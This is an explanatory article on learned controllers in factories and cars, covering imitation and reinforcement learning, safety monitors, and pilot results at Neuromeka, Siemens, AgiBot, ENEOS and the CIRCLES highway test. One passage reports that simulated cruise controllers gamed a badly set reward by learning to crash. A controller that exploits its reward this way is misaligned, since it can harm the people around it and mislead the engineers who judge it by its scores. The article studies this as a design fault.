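# Learned control in factories and vehicles, and the safety of machines that correct their own errors

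## How machines learn to act and how they correct their errors

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands for motors, brakes or steering. In learned control, the controller's behaviour comes from training on data or experience instead of hand-written rules. For decades, engineers wrote the rules for factory robots and cars, such as "move to this point, close the gripper, move to that point". These programs are fast and predictable as long as every part lies where the programmer assumed it would. They fail when parts bend, shift or vary from one piece to the next, and companies have begun to train controllers mainly for those jobs.

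A machine that does physical work has to correct errors constantly, whether or not it was trained. Most corrections leave the controller unchanged. Some machines also alter their own controller from experience, so the machine in use differs from the one that engineers tested. The two cases carry different risks and allow engineers to give different guarantees.

### The feedback loop

In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a robot arm that has to push the tip of a thin cable through a hole in a circuit board. Their company, Neuromeka, ran the robot on an electric-motor production line. The gap between cable and hole is 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres. The cable bends a little differently each time, the holes vary in position, and depth cameras are unreliable on such thin, shiny parts.

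A robot that replayed a recorded path would take no account of any of this. Engineers call that open-loop control, because the commands do not depend on the result. In closed-loop or feedback control, sensors measure what happened, a computer uses the measurement to calculate the next command, motors carry it out, and the cycle repeats. Course material from Caltech treats this loop of sensing, computation and actuation as the central concept of control. A car's cruise control, for example, compares the measured speed with the chosen speed and adjusts the throttle.

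Robot arms that learn usually run two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop is very fast, and engineers write it by hand. Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview*, the manual for one such arm, specifies 1,000 measurements and 1,000 commands per second. A common choice for the inner loop is an impedance controller, which makes the arm behave like a spring with a shock absorber. Leaving out some correction terms, its rule is

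F = k·e + d·ė

where F is the force, e is the gap between the target position and the actual position, ė is the rate at which that gap changes, k is the stiffness and d the damping. The outer loop supplies the target. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) the learned controller sends a new target ten times a second, so the inner loop runs 100 cycles on each one.

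The stiffness determines how hard the arm presses if the cable's tip catches on the rim of the hole. If the target lies 5 millimetres further on and the stiffness is 2,000 newtons per metre, the arm presses with 10 newtons until a new target arrives. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training robots, notes that too stiff a controller may bend a connector's fragile pins, while too soft a controller struggles to move the part into place quickly. Its fast loop therefore limits the target whenever the arm is in contact, which keeps the spring force bounded even when the learned controller outputs a bad target.

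### Learning from demonstrations and from trial and error

The outer loop on the Neuromeka robot is a neural network, a function with many adjustable values called parameters. Its inputs are small image crops centred on the target hole, the hole's position in each camera image, and the gripper's position. It outputs a short series of small movements, at 20 per second, and an estimate of the probability that the cable is already in the hole. Researchers also call a learned controller like this a policy.

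Kim and colleagues set the parameters by imitation learning, which trains a controller to reproduce recorded human demonstrations. An operator steered the arm through 180 insertions, totalling about 19 minutes. Training then adjusted the parameters until the network's movements were close to the operator's in the same situations. Kernbach, Bargmann and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly*, used up to 300 demonstrations and reached a success rate of just over 90 per cent across five connector shapes. That rate is respectable for an empirical study, but a factory would probably want far fewer failures.

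Imitation is limited by its recordings, which cover only the situations the operator encountered. Early versions of the Neuromeka controllers failed on motor positions absent from the training data. Engineers call this difference between training and working conditions distribution shift. The team let the controllers run until they failed, recorded a person's corrections from those failed states, and trained the controllers again. For cable insertion, this added five recordings totaling 16 seconds.

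In reinforcement learning (RL), a machine learns from an expert's evaluation of what it did, instead of from a demonstration of how to do the task (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). At each step the machine is in a state (for example, the position of a cable tip and the camera images), takes an action (a small movement) and receives a reward, which is a number. The reward can be simple. In *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), robots at the company Physical Intelligence practised plugging in Ethernet cables and chargers, and a person marked each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure.

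Training aims at the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here G is the discounted return and γ is the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step for ever gives a return of 10. The cable task has a single reward of 1 at the end. With γ = 0.99 and 20 steps a second, the return is about 0.68 for an insertion that takes two seconds and about 0.37 for one that takes five. Training therefore favours fast insertions, even though the reward has no term for speed.

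The same movement can turn out differently on different days, so training maximises the expected discounted return, which is the average over possible outcomes. A value estimate is a prediction of that average from a given state. Santana gives the example of a state from which three courses of events can follow, with returns of 5, 10 and −5. A policy that leads to them with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 gives the state a value of 0.5. A second policy, with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, gives it a value of 7.5 and so looks better. Many RL methods train one network to estimate values and use its estimates to shift the controller towards higher-scoring actions, so wrong estimates shift the controller in the wrong direction.

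A robot has to try a new movement to find out whether it is better. This is called exploration. When Kim and colleagues looked into RL for their station, exploration repeatedly damaged the tips of the cable and the soldering iron, which is one reason they chose imitation. In a moving car, exploration could cause a collision.

Simulation lets a controller explore without damaging real parts. *InsertAnything* (2026) trained a controller on one simulated task, inserting a hexagonal part. With no further training, the controller succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts at eight real insertion tasks that were new to it. Results like this depend on how well the simulator matches the real world. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, list the usual mismatches: friction, mass, the look of camera images, and the delay between sensing and movement. As the real robot wears, it differs further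 from the simulated one.

The newest learned controllers for robots are vision-language-action (VLA) models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot motions. Kadam and Parsa (2026) explain in *Vision-Language-Action Models* that developers start from a network already trained on images and text from the internet and train it further on robot data. Most recent models have three to seven billion parameters, and large ones run at only a few cycles a second. To keep the robot moving smoothly, they output a chunk of future movements at once. The model that Xu and colleagues started from produces 50 movements covering one second, and the robot may carry out 20 of them before the next calculation. During those 0.4 seconds, new camera images don't affect the chosen motion, and only the fast inner loop corrects errors.

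### Four kinds of correction

The corrections differ in what they change and in how long they take.

| Correction | What changes | Typical time | Cable robot | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback by a fixed controller | The next command | Milliseconds | The arm adjusts its force as the tip touches the board | Cruise control adds throttle on a hill |
| Recovery action | The manoeuvre under way | Seconds | The arm pulls the cable back and tries again | The car pulls over after a crash |
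| Learning in operation | The controller's parameters | Minutes to days | The controller adapts to a new batch of cables over many insertions | A steering controller would adapt to worn tyres over several days |
| Software update | The installed version of the controller | Weeks | Engineers retrain on recorded failures and install the result | The manufacturer retrains on data from many cars and sends out a new version |

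A learned controller belongs in the first row if its parameters stay fixed while the machine works. The movements of such a "frozen" controller are ordinary feedback, only slower than the inner loop. In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) make a similar division for walking robots, between a fast loop that runs over milliseconds to seconds and leaves the controller unchanged, and a slow loop that changes it over hours to months. They find that most of these robots use frozen controllers today.

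A machine has to detect a failure before it can recover. The cable robot uses a load cell, a force sensor under the motor, because a stuck cable is hard to tell from an inserted one in the camera images. When the force is too high, the arm retracts by a random distance between 2.5 and 4 millimetres and tries again. Engineers wrote that rule and can say exactly when it applies. Machines can also learn to retry through training. The VLA model of Xu and colleagues often approached the socket, drew back, readjusted and tried again, sometimes several times, although it had no written retry rule. In both cases, a missed failure leads to no recovery, and a false alarm triggers an unnecessary manoeuvre, which in traffic may be worse than the supposed fault.

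Learning in operation has attracted the most hope, and probably the most worry. Xu and colleagues kept the large model frozen and let two small networks learn while the robot practised, one to estimate values and one to edit the large model's movements. A penalty discouraged edits that strayed far from the original. Each task took 400 to 1,000 attempts, or between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data. The hardest phase of the work became up to three times faster. On the Ethernet socket, the robot largely stopped backing off and instead pressed and wiggled the connector until it slid in, a movement that appears nowhere in the human demonstrations. This was supervised practice, not production, and a person graded every attempt and could take over. Unlike a retry, this kind of correction left the robot with behaviour that nobody had shown it or checked in advance, and a long series of such changes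 can also make a machine unstable.

Behdin and colleagues argue that machines should do more to keep learning after deployment. They call the present habit "train-then-fix", in which developers train a controller, freeze it, and retrain it once its performance has dropped. They argue that the world after deployment keeps changing and holds more than any training phase can cover, so a machine that ignores a usable reward signal wastes information. The argument seems strong on performance. However, their two production successes are a code-completion tool and the matching of drivers to passengers at the ride company Lyft. A bad experiment in those settings leads to a useless suggestion or a longer wait, but one with a robot arm or a car can injure someone.

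A software update can change a machine's controller as much as weeks of learning in operation. Engineers prepare the update away from the machine and can test it before it does any work, but a machine that learns in operation may already be using its changed controller on the next attempt.

### Why factories and roads became early test beds

Factories suit trial and error because they repeat the same task thousands of times. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) uses this repetition to learn to insert an industrial connector with a tolerance of 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres. Scripted motions handle the approach and everything after contact, and reinforcement learning handles only the uncertain insertion. Another scripted motion returns the robot to the start so that it can practise without a person resetting the scene. Driving is also repetitive, because a car follows lanes and meets junctions all day, but the other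 people in the scene are never quite the same.

Success is also easy to measure, at least in a factory. The cable is either in the hole or not, and a pull test and an electrical test on the finished motor show whether the joint holds. On the road, arrivals and hard braking are easy to record, but serious crashes are so much rarer that it takes a great deal of driving to find out whether one controller has fewer of them than another.

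Small improvements save money or lives in both factories and vehicles. If a motor needs three insertions and each succeeds 99 per cent of the time, about 97 in 100 motors are assembled correctly. Raising the success rate to 99.9 per cent per insertion increases that to about 99.7. Saving a second per part also adds up over a shift, as does a slightly lower crash rate over a large fleet.

The factory and car industries practiced safety engineering long before they used learned controllers. Factories have fences, emergency stops, and limits on speed and force near people. Cars are subject to crash standards and recalls, and their brakes are built to tolerate faults. These protections let engineers use a learned controller without trusting it completely.

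Factory protections do not carry over to roads, because a car can still be in danger, or cause it, after it stops. A factory can fence a robot off or stop it when someone comes near. The Neuromeka cell had no fence, so a sensor slowed the arm as a worker approached and triggered a protective stop, a halt ordered by the safety system, if the worker came closer still. Once the arm stands still, the danger has usually passed, unless it has already pinned someone. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour that brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about four seconds and 55 metres to stop. It may then stand in a lane of traffic where other vehicles can hit it, or block an ambulance. An automated vehicle that cannot continue its trip should therefore reach a stable stopped state, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. Much of the difficulty lies in choosing where to stop and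 how to get there. A factory also controls who enters the building, while nobody controls who steps onto a road.

The evidence on the safety of these machines is uneven. A company's report can show that a controller worked on a certain line or route, but the company chose where to run it and what to publish. Theory explains how a correction can do harm, but not how often it does. Experiments can isolate a cause, though mostly on a few robots in a laboratory. An accident report reconstructs one event in detail without showing how common such events are, while crash statistics give rates but seldom causes. A mathematical proof covers every case, but only within its assumptions. Tests of a supervising component cover only the faults that the testers thought of. Approval rules set out what a company must demonstrate, but they are not themselves evidence that the machine is safe.

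## Factory reports: how trained controllers reach the production line

Companies that bring a learned controller into a factory mostly follow the same route. They pick one step that fixed motions handle badly, gather data for it, train a controller, limit the robot's speed and force, try it on a line, and put the products through the usual quality checks. This can take a year or more, even when there are only minutes of training data. In the best-documented cases, the controller no longer learns by the time it works on real products.

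### Choosing a task and teaching it

On Neuromeka's motor line, dedicated machines already wound the coils and welded the motor parts, but a person still inserted and soldered the three power cables. Kim and colleagues automated only this cable work, and they used learning only for the movements where parts differ from one motor to the next.

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes Siemens's attempt at a looser job, using a two-armed robot at a factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot has to pick a transparent bag of accessories from a pile, push it into the gap beside a product in a cardboard box, and leave nothing sticking up, so that the box can close flat. A person would shake the bag to settle its contents and then curl it to fit. The team gave up both movements because operators could not demonstrate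 them consistently by remote control, and because the VLA model the team trained has no memory of earlier images, which makes a repeated motion like shaking hard to reproduce. Instead, one arm lifts the bag so that gravity settles the contents, and the other presses down whatever still protrudes.

Zhu and colleagues recorded about 900 demonstrations in a laboratory copy of the workstation, then had roughly two weeks in the factory. They began there with 693 demonstrations under easy conditions, with few bags and settled contents. Another 199 showed how to move a badly placed bag before grasping it, 1,401 matched real production, and 242 showed how to recover from mistakes such as a failed grasp. The team moved on to a harder round only after the controller succeeded in at least 70 per cent of test attempts.

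The factory recordings came to about ten hours, some 30 times what Neuromeka used for cable insertion, but the success rate still fell short of the team's expectations. In the final tests, the robot had to empty a bin of 30 bags. The most common fault, in 65 per cent of failed attempts, was that some of the contents stayed on top of the product. In one of these tests, certain faults occurred in 7.7 per cent of the failures, or one in 13, so at least 13 of the roughly 30 attempts must have failed. The team attributes many failures to cameras with a poor view of the bag. It also suspects that its recovery demonstrations were partly to blame, because operators had steered the robot into each failed state themselves, and the controller may fail in other ways.

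A large pretrained model does not seem to remove the need for this kind of work. Kim and colleagues trained the same VLA model, π0.5, on their own recordings and compared it with their small, purpose-built controllers. The small controllers succeeded in more than 99 per cent of 150 trials on each task. On cable insertion, the VLA model did worse than conventional programs that locate the cable and the hole in the camera images. The comparison puts the VLA model at somewhat of a disadvantage, since 20 minutes of data is very little for a network of that size.

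### Neuromeka's motor line

A task scheduler runs the Neuromeka station. It is a hand-written list of steps with rules for when to go on to the next one. The station picks up a motor, places it in a holder, inserts a cable, solders it, repeats this for the other two cables, and cleans the soldering iron. Most steps are fixed motions, but for three the scheduler calls a learned controller, which signals when its step is complete. Engineers therefore know which step was under way when something went wrong, and they can add a check to one step without retraining the rest.

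Learning to grasp the motor took about 8 minutes of recordings, learning to insert cables just under 20, and learning to bring the soldering iron to the joint about 4. A network that finds the holes in the camera images needed another 9 minutes. The insertion and soldering controllers imitate an operator's movements. The grasping controller instead estimates from the wrist camera's image how far the gripper is from the right position, then moves it there. It repeats this with new images until the remaining error is under half a centimetre and half a degree.

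Training, mainly by imitation, ended before the production run, and Kim and colleagues describe no changes to the controllers during it. The run is therefore evidence about frozen controllers, and we can't use it to judge how safe the station would be if its controllers kept learning.

The robot produced 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes. Each motor has three cables, so the robot performed 324 insertion-and-soldering operations, of which 322 (99.4 per cent) succeeded. Both failed joints were on black cables. Each motor has only one black cable, so two motors needed repair and about 98 per cent were right first time. A motor took 159 seconds on average, compared with 141 for experienced workers. That average excludes slowdowns and pauses for people nearby; dividing the whole run by 108 gives about 172 seconds per motor. The running time excludes three stoppages, one for a jam in the solder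 feeder and two because the operator had forgotten to load cables.

The slower robot can still raise output, because it needs a person only every 12 to 15 minutes. In between, the worker can run a neighbouring machine and test finished motors. Kim and colleagues estimate that this would increase output by 81 to 99 per cent at that production stage and by about 5 per cent across the whole motor line.

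Some of the 322 successes needed the force-triggered retry, in which the robot pulls the cable back by a random distance. The randomness probably helps, because a frozen network given the same image again is likely to repeat the same movement. If the robot hasn't finished the insertion within a time limit, it throws the cable away and fetches another. This happened in 0.9 per cent of operations, or about three times.

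The robot did not retry the two failed insertions because it had registered both as successes. In each case, the tip of the cable caught on the rim of the hole. The robot kept pushing and bent the cable until it snapped into the hole, and the cable and gripper began to vibrate. The cable was fully inserted for a moment, the network's estimate of success passed its threshold of 0.95, and the scheduler immediately ended the insertion. When the vibration stopped, the cable was only partly in, and it came loose during later handling. A worker found both faults at routine inspection and repaired each in about 47 seconds.

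Engineers have since changed the rule so that the success signal must last for half a second, and added checks for seven other problems, such as missing cables and motors of the wrong size. They made these changes after the run of 108 motors, so that run did not test them. In separate stress tests, the check for bad solder joints detected only 78 per cent of them, so the station still depends on people inspecting its output.

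The station had no fence, and the system that protected workers was itself partly learned. A laser scanner in one corner measured the distance to nearby surfaces. Software divided the space into cubes of 5 centimetres and marked those the robot filled. Ten times a second, a neural network estimated which of the remaining cubes contained an obstacle, including cubes the robot hid from the scanner. If more than 0.1 per cent of the working area appeared occupied, the robot stopped. If the obstacle was only in the surrounding zone, which reached 30 to 60 centimetres beyond the table, the robot slowed to 70 per cent of its normal speed. It resumed by itself when the person left.

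Kim and colleagues trained this network on simulated boxes that moved at random in place of people. They added less than eight minutes of real scans of the station with nobody present, because the network had been mistaking cables and tubes for obstacles. Its ability to detect a person therefore comes entirely from simulation. The monitor added an estimated 9 per cent to production time, while a simpler rule that stops the robot whenever anything comes within 20 centimetres of the table would have added 23 per cent. The team does not report how often the network would miss a person, the most important figure for safety.

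Kim and colleagues calculated how hard the robot could hit someone at its reduced speed. The arm would carry at most 0.295 joules, below the limit of 0.49 for a hand but well above the 0.11 for a face. They consider a blow to the face unlikely because the arms work between 0.9 and 1.2 metres above the floor. However, a worker bending over the table could have their head at that height. Energy grows with the square of speed, so slowing to 43 per cent of normal speed instead of 70 would reduce it to 0.295 × (0.43/0.70)², or about 0.11 joules. The calculation covers only blunt impacts, but one of the arms holds a soldering iron. They call the monitor a research prototype and did not seek safety certification for it.

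### Training in simulation for a real assembly task

Neuromeka's engineers had also tried reinforcement learning on the real station. Besides damaging parts, training often settled on poor solutions and needed a lot of human help. Training in simulation avoids the damage, but the controller then has to work on a real robot after training only on a simulated one.

NVIDIA has published the whole procedure for a task in which a robot arm slides gears onto shafts. Ordinary planning software chooses how to grasp a gear. Of two controllers trained by reinforcement learning, one moves the arm to a given position and the other inserts the gear. The insertion controller's reward increases as the gear gets closer to the base of its shaft and decreases for abrupt movements. Many copies of the robot can be trained at the same time in simulation.

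No simulator matches a real arm exactly, so the developers varied the values they could not know, a technique called domain randomisation. These included the friction and damping of the joints, the settings of the inner control loop, the measurement noise, and the size of the gear and its position in the gripper. A controller that copes with the whole range has a good chance of coping with the real robot, provided that the real values lie within that range. The technique does not prepare the controller for faults that nobody thought to vary, such as a chipped gear tooth.

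On the real arm, vision software estimates where the gears are, and the learned controller produces new targets for the joints 60 times a second. An impedance controller turns those targets into motor torques 500 times a second. It lets the arm give way on contact, which limits the force that errors in the estimated positions can cause. Most industrial robots do not accept torque commands, so the manufacturer, Universal Robots, had to provide a new interface. NVIDIA then ran the controllers on the arm with no further training and showed the result in a video. NVIDIA explains the method well but gives no success rate on the real robot, so there is little evidence of how reliable it is.

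*Refinery* (2025) reports that assembly controllers of this type originally had an average success rate of about 84 per cent. Starting each attempt from a position where the controller tends to do well raised that to 94.5 per cent without changing the controller. Adding further training, which an optimisation method concentrated on promising conditions, raised it to 96 per cent. That rate would still be low for a product that needs several such steps.

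### AgiBot and Longcheer

In November 2025 the Chinese robot maker AgiBot announced that it had used reinforcement learning on a pilot line at Longcheer Technology, which makes electronics for other brands. Here the trial and error took place on physical robots. AgiBot (2025) called the project "the first application of real-world reinforcement learning in real industrial robotics". The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) makes the narrower claim that it was AgiBot's own first use of the method on an active line. According to the company, in "near-production" conditions the robots learned new skills within tens of minutes, adjusted to shifts in the position of parts, and completed 100 per cent of their tasks over extended operation.

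The account in The Robot Report omits the task, the number of attempts, the number of failures during training, the measures that protected people and parts while the robots explored, and whether learning continued once the robots were at work. Given Neuromeka's broken soldering tips, an engineer would especially want to know what was damaged during training.

The short training time is believable. *Models Matter* (2026) describes skills learned within 30 minutes for assembly tasks at four industrial partners, such as assembling a control cabinet and a bus module. In 50 consecutive full runs of each assembly, only one attempt at one subtask failed. A 100 per cent success rate over an unstated number of attempts is harder to judge, because it could mean ten successes or ten thousand.

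More detailed results followed in 2026, but for a simpler job. AgiBot's G2 robots take tablets from a conveyor belt at Longcheer's factory in Nanchang, place them in testing machines and then sort them. The robots started on a secondary line in December 2025 and moved to the main line in March 2026, according to Zhang (2026) in *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*. In April, AgiBot (2026) reported that they had run for more than 140 hours in total, with a success rate of over 99 per cent and less than 4 per cent of time lost to stoppages. In June, it broadcast six days of their work live. AgiBot counted 64,828 tasks in 64 hours and reported a success rate of 99.99 per cent, which would mean about six failures.

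Zhang describes some problems that the company's summaries leave out. Early in the broadcast, one robot lost contact with a testing machine, two tablets ended up stacked together, and a person had to step in. The robot reported the fault, switched to another station and was working again about two minutes later. Between the first installation and the broadcast, engineers fixed about 60 problems, including misread sensors that had led to robot collisions. Zhang does not say what the robots hit or whether anyone was nearby.

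It is unclear how much of this success AgiBot owes to reinforcement learning. Its April announcement mentions the method once, in a list with simulation and on-board computing. Li Long, who runs Longcheer's robotics business, told Zhang that engineers still have to train the robots for every new application. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports that retraining for a different product takes up to four hours. This sounds more like updating software than like a robot learning while it works. Separate projects, including AgiBot's Learning While Deploying and KinetIQ Ascend from the company Humanoid, address that kind of learning.

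Manufacturers appear satisfied enough to order more. In November 2026, Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026) reported plans to use dozens of G2 robots at Lens Technology, again to load and unload testing machines.

### A distillation column in Japan

Reinforcement learning had been controlling part of a chemical plant for more than three years before AgiBot's announcement. At a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which now belongs to ENEOS Materials, a distillation column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level and use as much waste heat as possible, which conventional automatic control had not managed to do. A sudden change in the weather could disrupt both.

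Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the control company Yokogawa, describes how Yokogawa and ENEOS trained and tested the controller. Engineers built a simulator from plant data and let the controller explore in it. They then compared its behaviour with plant records and trained it further if they could not explain what it did. For the next six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, they would have reviewed about 17,000 recommendations. Operators could not check the Neuromeka robot this way, because it makes 20 small movements a second.

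The controller operated the valves directly only after that. Fixed rules limited its commands, and operators could switch it off and return to conventional control. The plant's existing alarms stayed active throughout, as did its interlocks, which automatically block or shut down equipment under unsafe conditions. Yoshiro Sakura, an ENEOS manager, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

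According to Yokogawa (2022), the controller ran the column for 35 days in early 2022, and all of the product met the required standard. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several calls from operators who asked whether they could stop the controller. It was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of, but the operators left it running. After nearly a year of testing, the plant adopted the system for regular use (Yokogawa, 2023). Control Global reports that it has now run for more than four years and has cut steam use by about 40 per cent compared with manual operation.

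The learning Yokogawa describes took place in the simulator, not while the controller ran the plant, although the company calls the controller "self-learning". Engineers installed a revised version in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown, and staff say they can go back to the present version if the next one performs poorly. The record is long and encouraging, but it seems to be another case of people training and checking controllers before using them.

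A new controller is also safer to try on the column than on a robot arm. The column's liquid level changes slowly enough for operators to notice a bad command and switch back, while an arm can break a part or a person's finger before anyone reacts. The plant's interlocks also did not depend on the new controller, whereas Neuromeka had to build a new monitor to work without a fence.

### How far to trust a maker's own figures

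Neuromeka's pilot showed that it is possible for a controller trained on 20 minutes of data to work through most of a shift and meet ordinary quality standards, which had been reasonable to doubt. The motors passed the same pull and electrical tests as any others. The team also published the causes of both failures, which are probably more useful to other engineers than the success rate.

Pilots are much weaker evidence about rare events. Two failures in 324 operations are consistent with a wide range of failure rates, and five hours without an injury are almost no evidence of how often injuries would occur over years of work. The chemical plant's four years are better evidence of reliability, but only for a single column with strong protections around it.

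Success rates from different announcements are also hard to compare, because companies choose what to count. AgiBot's 99.99 per cent would mean about six failures if it is a share of the 64,828 tasks, but about two if it is a share of the 17,625 tablets that left the line. CnTechPost describes an eight-hour run in April with 2,283 tasks and no errors. The Financial Daily, apparently writing about the same run, gives a success rate above 99.5 per cent with "no major failure", which would allow up to 11 failed tasks. The run averaged one task every 12.6 seconds, but a G2 robot takes 18 to 20 seconds for a single operation, so either several robots shared the work or a "task" is less than a full operation.

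Companies also have little reason to publish a pilot that went badly. Siemens published one, and its packaging robot may be more typical than the successes. Company reports would be more useful if they included every attempt, stoppage and human intervention, and the date of every software change. AgiBot's engineers fixed some 60 problems at Longcheer over about half a year, so the robots in the June broadcast differed somewhat from those that started work in December, and hours from the two periods cannot simply be added together.

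## Road reports: how trained driving controllers reach the public road

Like Neuromeka, developers of driving controllers usually start with recordings of people doing the job. Far more of these recordings are available for driving than for factory work. According to PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, the company's self-driving trucks build on more than 7 million miles of expert driving. A controller trained only on such recordings can drift out of its lane, so several companies also train theirs by trial and error in a simulator.

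### Why imitation drifts

Imitation training compares the controller's output with what the human driver did at the same moment. It does not account for how that output would have affected what happened next, although on the road every command changes what the cameras see. NVIDIA, which publishes software for training driving models, calls this open-loop training and notes that most vision-language-action (VLA) models for driving learn this way.

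If a car travelling at 30 metres per second has a heading half a degree off, it moves sideways by 26 centimetres every second, and after four seconds it is about a metre from the centre of the lane. The recorded drivers corrected such errors early, so few of the images show the road from that position. The controller is less accurate there, so its next error is likely to be larger. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues explain in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024) that cars trained this way can eventually leave the road or stop keeping a safe distance from the car ahead.

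A rough calculation shows how quickly the problem can grow with the length of a trip. Let a trip have T steps, and let the controller make a mistake at each step with a small probability ε. In the worst case, it never finds its way back to familiar states, so a mistake at step t spoils all the T − t steps that follow. The expected number of bad steps is then about

ε(T − 1) + ε(T − 2) + … ≈ εT²/2

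as long as εT is small. At ten steps a second, a ten-minute trip has 6,000 steps. If ε is one in 100,000, the controller spends 180 steps, or 18 seconds, off course on average. A controller that recovered at once from every mistake would average 0.06 steps. Doubling the length of the trip quadruples the first figure but only doubles the second. Real controllers fall somewhere in between, because they do recover from many small errors.

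Neuromeka recorded a person's corrections from the states in which the robot had failed. Jang and colleagues describe a systematic version of this method called DAgger. The learner drives in simulation, an expert supplies the right action for each unfamiliar state, and the learner then trains on those actions too. Their expert was another control program, because human drivers cause the traffic jams the researchers wanted to remove. In ten simulated traffic scenarios, the expert saved an average of 16.57 per cent of energy and its imitator saved 14.50 per cent, although the imitator could use only what a single car can sense. The method works well when such an expert exists, but for most driving the only available expert is a person, who can't label millions of simulated states and whose own skill roughly limits how well the learner can drive.

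### What a reward can get wrong

Reinforcement learning in simulation needs no expert. The controller drives the simulated car itself, so it reaches the states that its own errors produce and can practise getting out of them. NVIDIA suggests starting with a simple reward:

R = progress − 10 × collision − 5 × off-road − 0.01 × distance

The last term is the distance from the path a human driver took through the same scene. NVIDIA also lists comfort among the usual terms. A designer could include it by subtracting a multiple of the squared acceleration, which penalises a hard stop more than a gentle one. Braking at 6 metres per second squared for one second would subtract 36 units, while losing the same speed at 2 metres per second squared over three seconds would subtract 12.

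The weights determine how much a crash lowers the score, and they can be set badly. Suppose progress is the share of the route completed, a collision counts as 1 and has a weight of 10, and the other terms are negligible. A cautious controller that completes 90 per cent of the route and never crashes scores 0.90. A more aggressive one that completes the whole route but crashes in one run out of 200 scores 1 − 10 × 0.005, or 0.95. Training would favour the second controller, even though it crashes too often for any company to put it on a road. Making the penalty a hundred times larger reverses the order, but then any controller that crashes more than once in 1,000 runs scores lower than one that stays parked, and early in training that probably includes every controller.

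Jang and colleagues trained a cruise controller to save fuel. Their first reward only penalized fuel use and acceleration. The simulated cars learned to crash, which avoided further penalties, presumably because a crash ended the run. They also left very large gaps to the car ahead. The second reward added a bonus of 1 for every time step and a penalty for gaps outside set limits, but the crashes continued and most controllers made fuel economy worse.

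The third version of the reward also counted the fuel used by the 24 cars behind, and extended further into the future. The crashes stopped, and fuel economy across the whole group improved by 20 per cent in simulation. But the car now stayed as far back as the rules allowed, so the team added a small penalty for the gap. Experienced engineers had thought each of these rewards reasonable. Simulation exposed the faults without real crashes, but only because the faults were large enough for someone to notice.

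If a simulated run ends at impact, the controller also gets no practice at what to do after a collision. In 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian while it pulled over after a collision.

### One hundred cars near Nashville

CIRCLES, a consortium of universities working with carmakers, tested the cruise controller on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022. The aim was to smooth out stop-and-go waves, in which dense traffic stops and restarts for no visible reason. Recruited drivers steered the cars, and the learned controller influenced only the speed.

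Jang and colleagues describe a fleet of 100 Nissan Rogues, while *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a mixed fleet of 100 cars, 97 of which ran this controller. The full fleet used it only on the Friday of the test week. On Wednesday and Thursday, the main group had somewhat more than 80 cars.

The controller's inputs included the car's speed, its recent accelerations, its current cruise control settings, and whether a vehicle was within about 80 metres ahead. They did not include that vehicle's distance or speed, because the team could not read those values on every model of car. A central server added a target speed, calculated from the cars' reports and from commercial traffic data about three minutes old. Below 60 miles per hour, the controller also received the target speeds for points 200 metres, 500 metres and 1 kilometre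 ahead.

The controller chose the maximum speed and the following gap (roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds) for the car's factory-fitted adaptive cruise control. A small computer entered these settings electronically, as if the driver had pressed the buttons on the steering wheel. As with the robot arms, the division of labour left the factory system to operate the throttle and brakes.

The team trained the controller in a simple single-lane simulator. The lead car replayed the speed of a real drive on Interstate 24, and the learning car and a line of simulated human drivers followed it. The team had tuned the simulated drivers so that small disturbances grew into waves. The training method, proximal policy optimisation, limits how far each update can move the controller from its previous version.

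One network was not enough. The one that worked best in congestion slowed free-flowing traffic by more than a quarter in simulation, so the team used it only below 60 miles per hour and trained another for higher speeds. The final reward for each time step was

r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v*)² − c₃E − c₄g

where a is the car's acceleration, v its speed, v* the server's target speed, E the average fuel use of the car and those behind it, and g is 1 if the gap ahead is too small or too large and 0 otherwise. The constants c₁ to c₄ set the weight of each penalty.

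Software first limited the requested speed to between 15 miles per hour below and 5 above the car's average over the last second, and then to between 20 and 73 miles per hour. A car travelling at 50 could therefore receive a setting from 35 to 55. The car could still stop in a jam despite the lower limit of 20, because the setting was only a maximum and the factory system still kept its distance from the car ahead. Lee and colleagues relied on that system for safety. It had its own forward radar, so a bad output from the network could not stop it from detecting the car ahead.

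The team froze the network after training, exported it to a file and loaded the file onto each car's computer. But engineers revised the surrounding software between mornings, and Lee and colleagues say their modular design let them choose a controller using data less than 24 hours old. These changes count as software updates, though far quicker ones than a carmaker would normally attempt.

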